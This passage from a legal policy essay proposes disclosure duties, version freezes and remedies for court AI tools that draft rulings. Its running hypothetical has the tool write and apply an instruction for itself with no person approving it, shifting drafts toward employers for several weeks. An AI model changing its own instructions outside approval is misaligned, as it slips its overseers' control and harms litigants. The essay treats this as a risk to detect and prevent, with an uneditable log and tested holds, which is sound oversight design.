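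Under Ferrario and Hatherley's framework, whether a change must be disclosed depends on which measurements the profile includes. With a threshold of 5 points, a profile containing only overall accuracy would not require disclosure, because the distance is 0.6 points. A profile containing all three rows of the table would require it, because the distance is 0.6 + 6 + 12 = 18.6 points. If the profile also set a minimum of 75% accuracy in employment cases, the tool would have dropped a level, and the court should stop using the new instruction. The framework relies on measurements made when an update is released. A tool that rewrites itself has no release date, so the court would have to measure after every saved instruction or at fixed intervals.

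No single threshold is enough for this tool. The component trigger detects the change earliest, Caputo's test gives the best reason to tell the employee, and the distance rule works only if someone measures employment cases separately.

### A duty designed for courts

The following design is original but borrows from all three proposals. No court or legislature has adopted it, and its numbers are starting points for argument. It includes a broad duty to tell the court about changes and a separate, narrower duty to tell the parties.

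| Who reports | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Vendor | Any change to the model or its filters | Before the change, under their contract |
| Vendor | Court | Every planned change, with test results for material ones | 30 days before release |
| Vendor, through an automatic log | Court | Every note, instruction or program the tool saves for itself | Before it takes effect |
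| Court | Parties whose papers the tool has processed or will process | Material changes | At least 14 days before the ruling |

The tool must not be able to edit the log. It may propose an instruction for itself, but the instruction should stay inactive until it passes the court's tests, just as a vendor's update would. If a provider cannot build in this delay, the court should turn off self-modification. The vendor could still install urgent security fixes immediately and report them within two working days.

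A change would be material, and the parties would hear about it, in any of these situations:

- The vendor replaces the underlying model.
- The tool takes on a new function, such as predicting appeals.
- The usual answer changes in more than 2% of all test motions, or more than 5% of any one type.
- The changes within one type of case favour one side more than chance would explain.

The duty would cover replacing the model whatever the tests show, because finding no change across a few hundred motions cannot rule out rare changes. The last two conditions need enough test motions of each type to separate an effect from noise. The duty would not cover routine additions of new legal decisions, since both sides can read those decisions themselves.

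The court should be told about a capability gain even if it changed no drafts, because a one-line edit to the tool's instructions could put the new ability to use. The parties would have nothing to respond to yet. A gain that did change drafts would be material, like any other change that affected them.

The vendor would run the first tests, and the court or a judicial council would check a sample using motions the vendor had never seen. The vendor would sign any classification of a change as immaterial. Ferrario and Hatherley likewise make the provider responsible for a documented decision that an update fell below the threshold. They also want deployers to acknowledge the notices they receive, so that nobody can later dispute who knew what. An arbitral institution that is both provider and deployer would report directly to the parties.

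Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that a disclosure cover changes in performance, changes in behaviour, the conditions in which the system works reliably, and the reason for the update in plain language. A litigant also needs to know which version handled her case and what she can do about it. Suppose the hold on self-written instructions fails, and the instruction about managers' remarks operates from 14 September until the court finds it on 2 October. The notice to the employee could fit on one page:

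| Heading | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| What the tool does | It drafts rulings on civil motions. A judge reviews every draft and decides the motion. |
| What changed | From 14 September to 2 October, the tool gave less weight to remarks by managers who had not made the decision to dismiss. |
| How it happened | The tool wrote this instruction for itself. No person approved it. The court has removed it. |
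| Measured effect | In 100 test motions by employers in employment cases, the tool's drafts favoured the employer in 62, up from 50. The court found no change in 900 other motions. |
| What is not known | The court has not measured the effect on judges' final rulings. |
| Your case | The tool processed your papers on 21 September, using the changed version. |
| What you can do | Within 14 days, you may file two pages on this point, ask for a new draft from the earlier version, or ask the judge to decide without the tool. |
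| Records | The court's clerk holds both versions of the instruction and the test results. |

The judge would need only one sentence above the draft: "The AI system changed on 14 September, so check how this draft treats managers' remarks." An expert appointed by the court could see the full log.

### Freezing the version during a case

The simplest way to keep an update from affecting a pending motion is to freeze the AI system's version from the first filing on that motion until the judge rules. Freezing it for the whole lawsuit would be fairer in theory, but lawsuits can last for years, and the supplier may retire the model before the case ends.

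Suppose a motion takes up to three months from filing to ruling, and the losing party then has two months to appeal. The vendor would have to keep each version available for five months after the last motion filed under it. That means running at most two versions at once with two updates a year, or three with four updates. If a party appeals, the court should keep the version for longer where it can, and should always keep the drafts and test results.

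The vendor can offer this only if its suppliers do. Anthropic retired one model 60 days after announcing the date, much less than five months. The contract should require the vendor to start new motions only on a snapshot that its supplier has promised to keep for at least five months. Without such a promise, the court would have to warn the parties at the start that the version might change. Replicate lets customers request old versions by their hash, which suggests that the obstacle is more commercial than technical.

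A freeze on changes to an AI system during a motion should keep the system's saved notes and self-written instructions as they were when the motion began. Its collection of legal documents should keep growing so that drafts reflect new appellate decisions, with a dated record of each edition.

Freezing can lead to unequal treatment. Two employees with identical claims could get drafts from different versions because one filed on 31 August and the other on 1 September. Courts and arbitral bodies already accept this kind of difference when new procedural rules apply only to cases filed on or after a certain date, as with new editions of the American Arbitration Association's rules. The difference is harder to accept if the old version has a known defect. The court should then end the freeze, repair the tool and tell both sides.

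### Pending and decided cases

Zhang and Yang offer a useful way to choose a response for motions still awaiting a ruling when a change comes to light. They separate three problems with a new AI evaluator. If all its scores have shifted but the ranking is intact, the user can adjust the scale. If cases have changed places in the ranking, the user must score them again. If the evaluator no longer distinguishes between cases, the user should not use it. They suggest that a test of about 200 calls can identify which problem is present, but present their cut-offs as a proposal.

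A court could adapt this. Adjusting the scale might work for a risk score that has risen by the same amount for everyone, but it would rarely work for draft rulings, because no formula can turn a draft that wrongly favors the employer into the correct one for the employee. The court would instead rerun the affected motions on the earlier version. If that version usually reached the same result, the case could go ahead. If it usually reached a different one, the judge should decide without either draft, preferably with help from a research attorney who had seen neither. The court would have to switch off a tool that wrote persuasive reasons for the same result in every case.

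Decided cases are harder, and Caputo's discussion of remedies concerns agencies. A court that finds an agency's AI-assisted decisions unlawful can set them aside, or send them back to the agency while leaving them in force. Caputo notes that setting aside every decision by a mass benefits system could leave benefits unresolved for millions of people, many of them unaffected by the flaw. He would often prefer to send decisions back, but accepts that a court may need to set them aside if the system systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.

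In civil litigation, reopening a ruling takes something away from an opponent who did nothing wrong. For example, an employer that won summary judgment on 25 September did not write the tool's instructions. A fair remedy should therefore reopen as few rulings as possible without making the employee prove something she cannot find out.

Suppose the court granted 40 employers' motions between 14 September and 2 October after using the changed tool. It could send the notice to both sides in all 40 cases and run each motion five times on each version, for a total of 400 drafts. Where the two versions' usual answers differed, the losing employee could ask the judge to reconsider without the tool. The original ruling would stand unless the judge now reached a different result. In the test, 12 of the 62 motions that the changed version granted would have failed under the old one, so the usual answers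 might differ in about 8 of the 40 cases. Fewer rulings than that might change, because the judges may have decided some of those motions on other grounds.

In the other 32 or so cases, the comparison would justify presuming that the change made no difference. An employee could rebut that presumption, for instance by pointing to a ruling that relied almost word for word on the instruction the system wrote for itself. In criminal cases the court should reconsider on weaker evidence, since a person's liberty is at stake and the state supplied the faulty tool.

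If a court or vendor failed to give a required notice, the presumption should be reversed, so that the ruling would stand only if the rerun, or a fresh decision by the judge, produced the same result. If nobody had kept the earlier version, the court could not run the comparison and would have to reconsider all 40 motions by hand. Cofone and Strandburg use a similar device, a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure when there are suspicious patterns of error.
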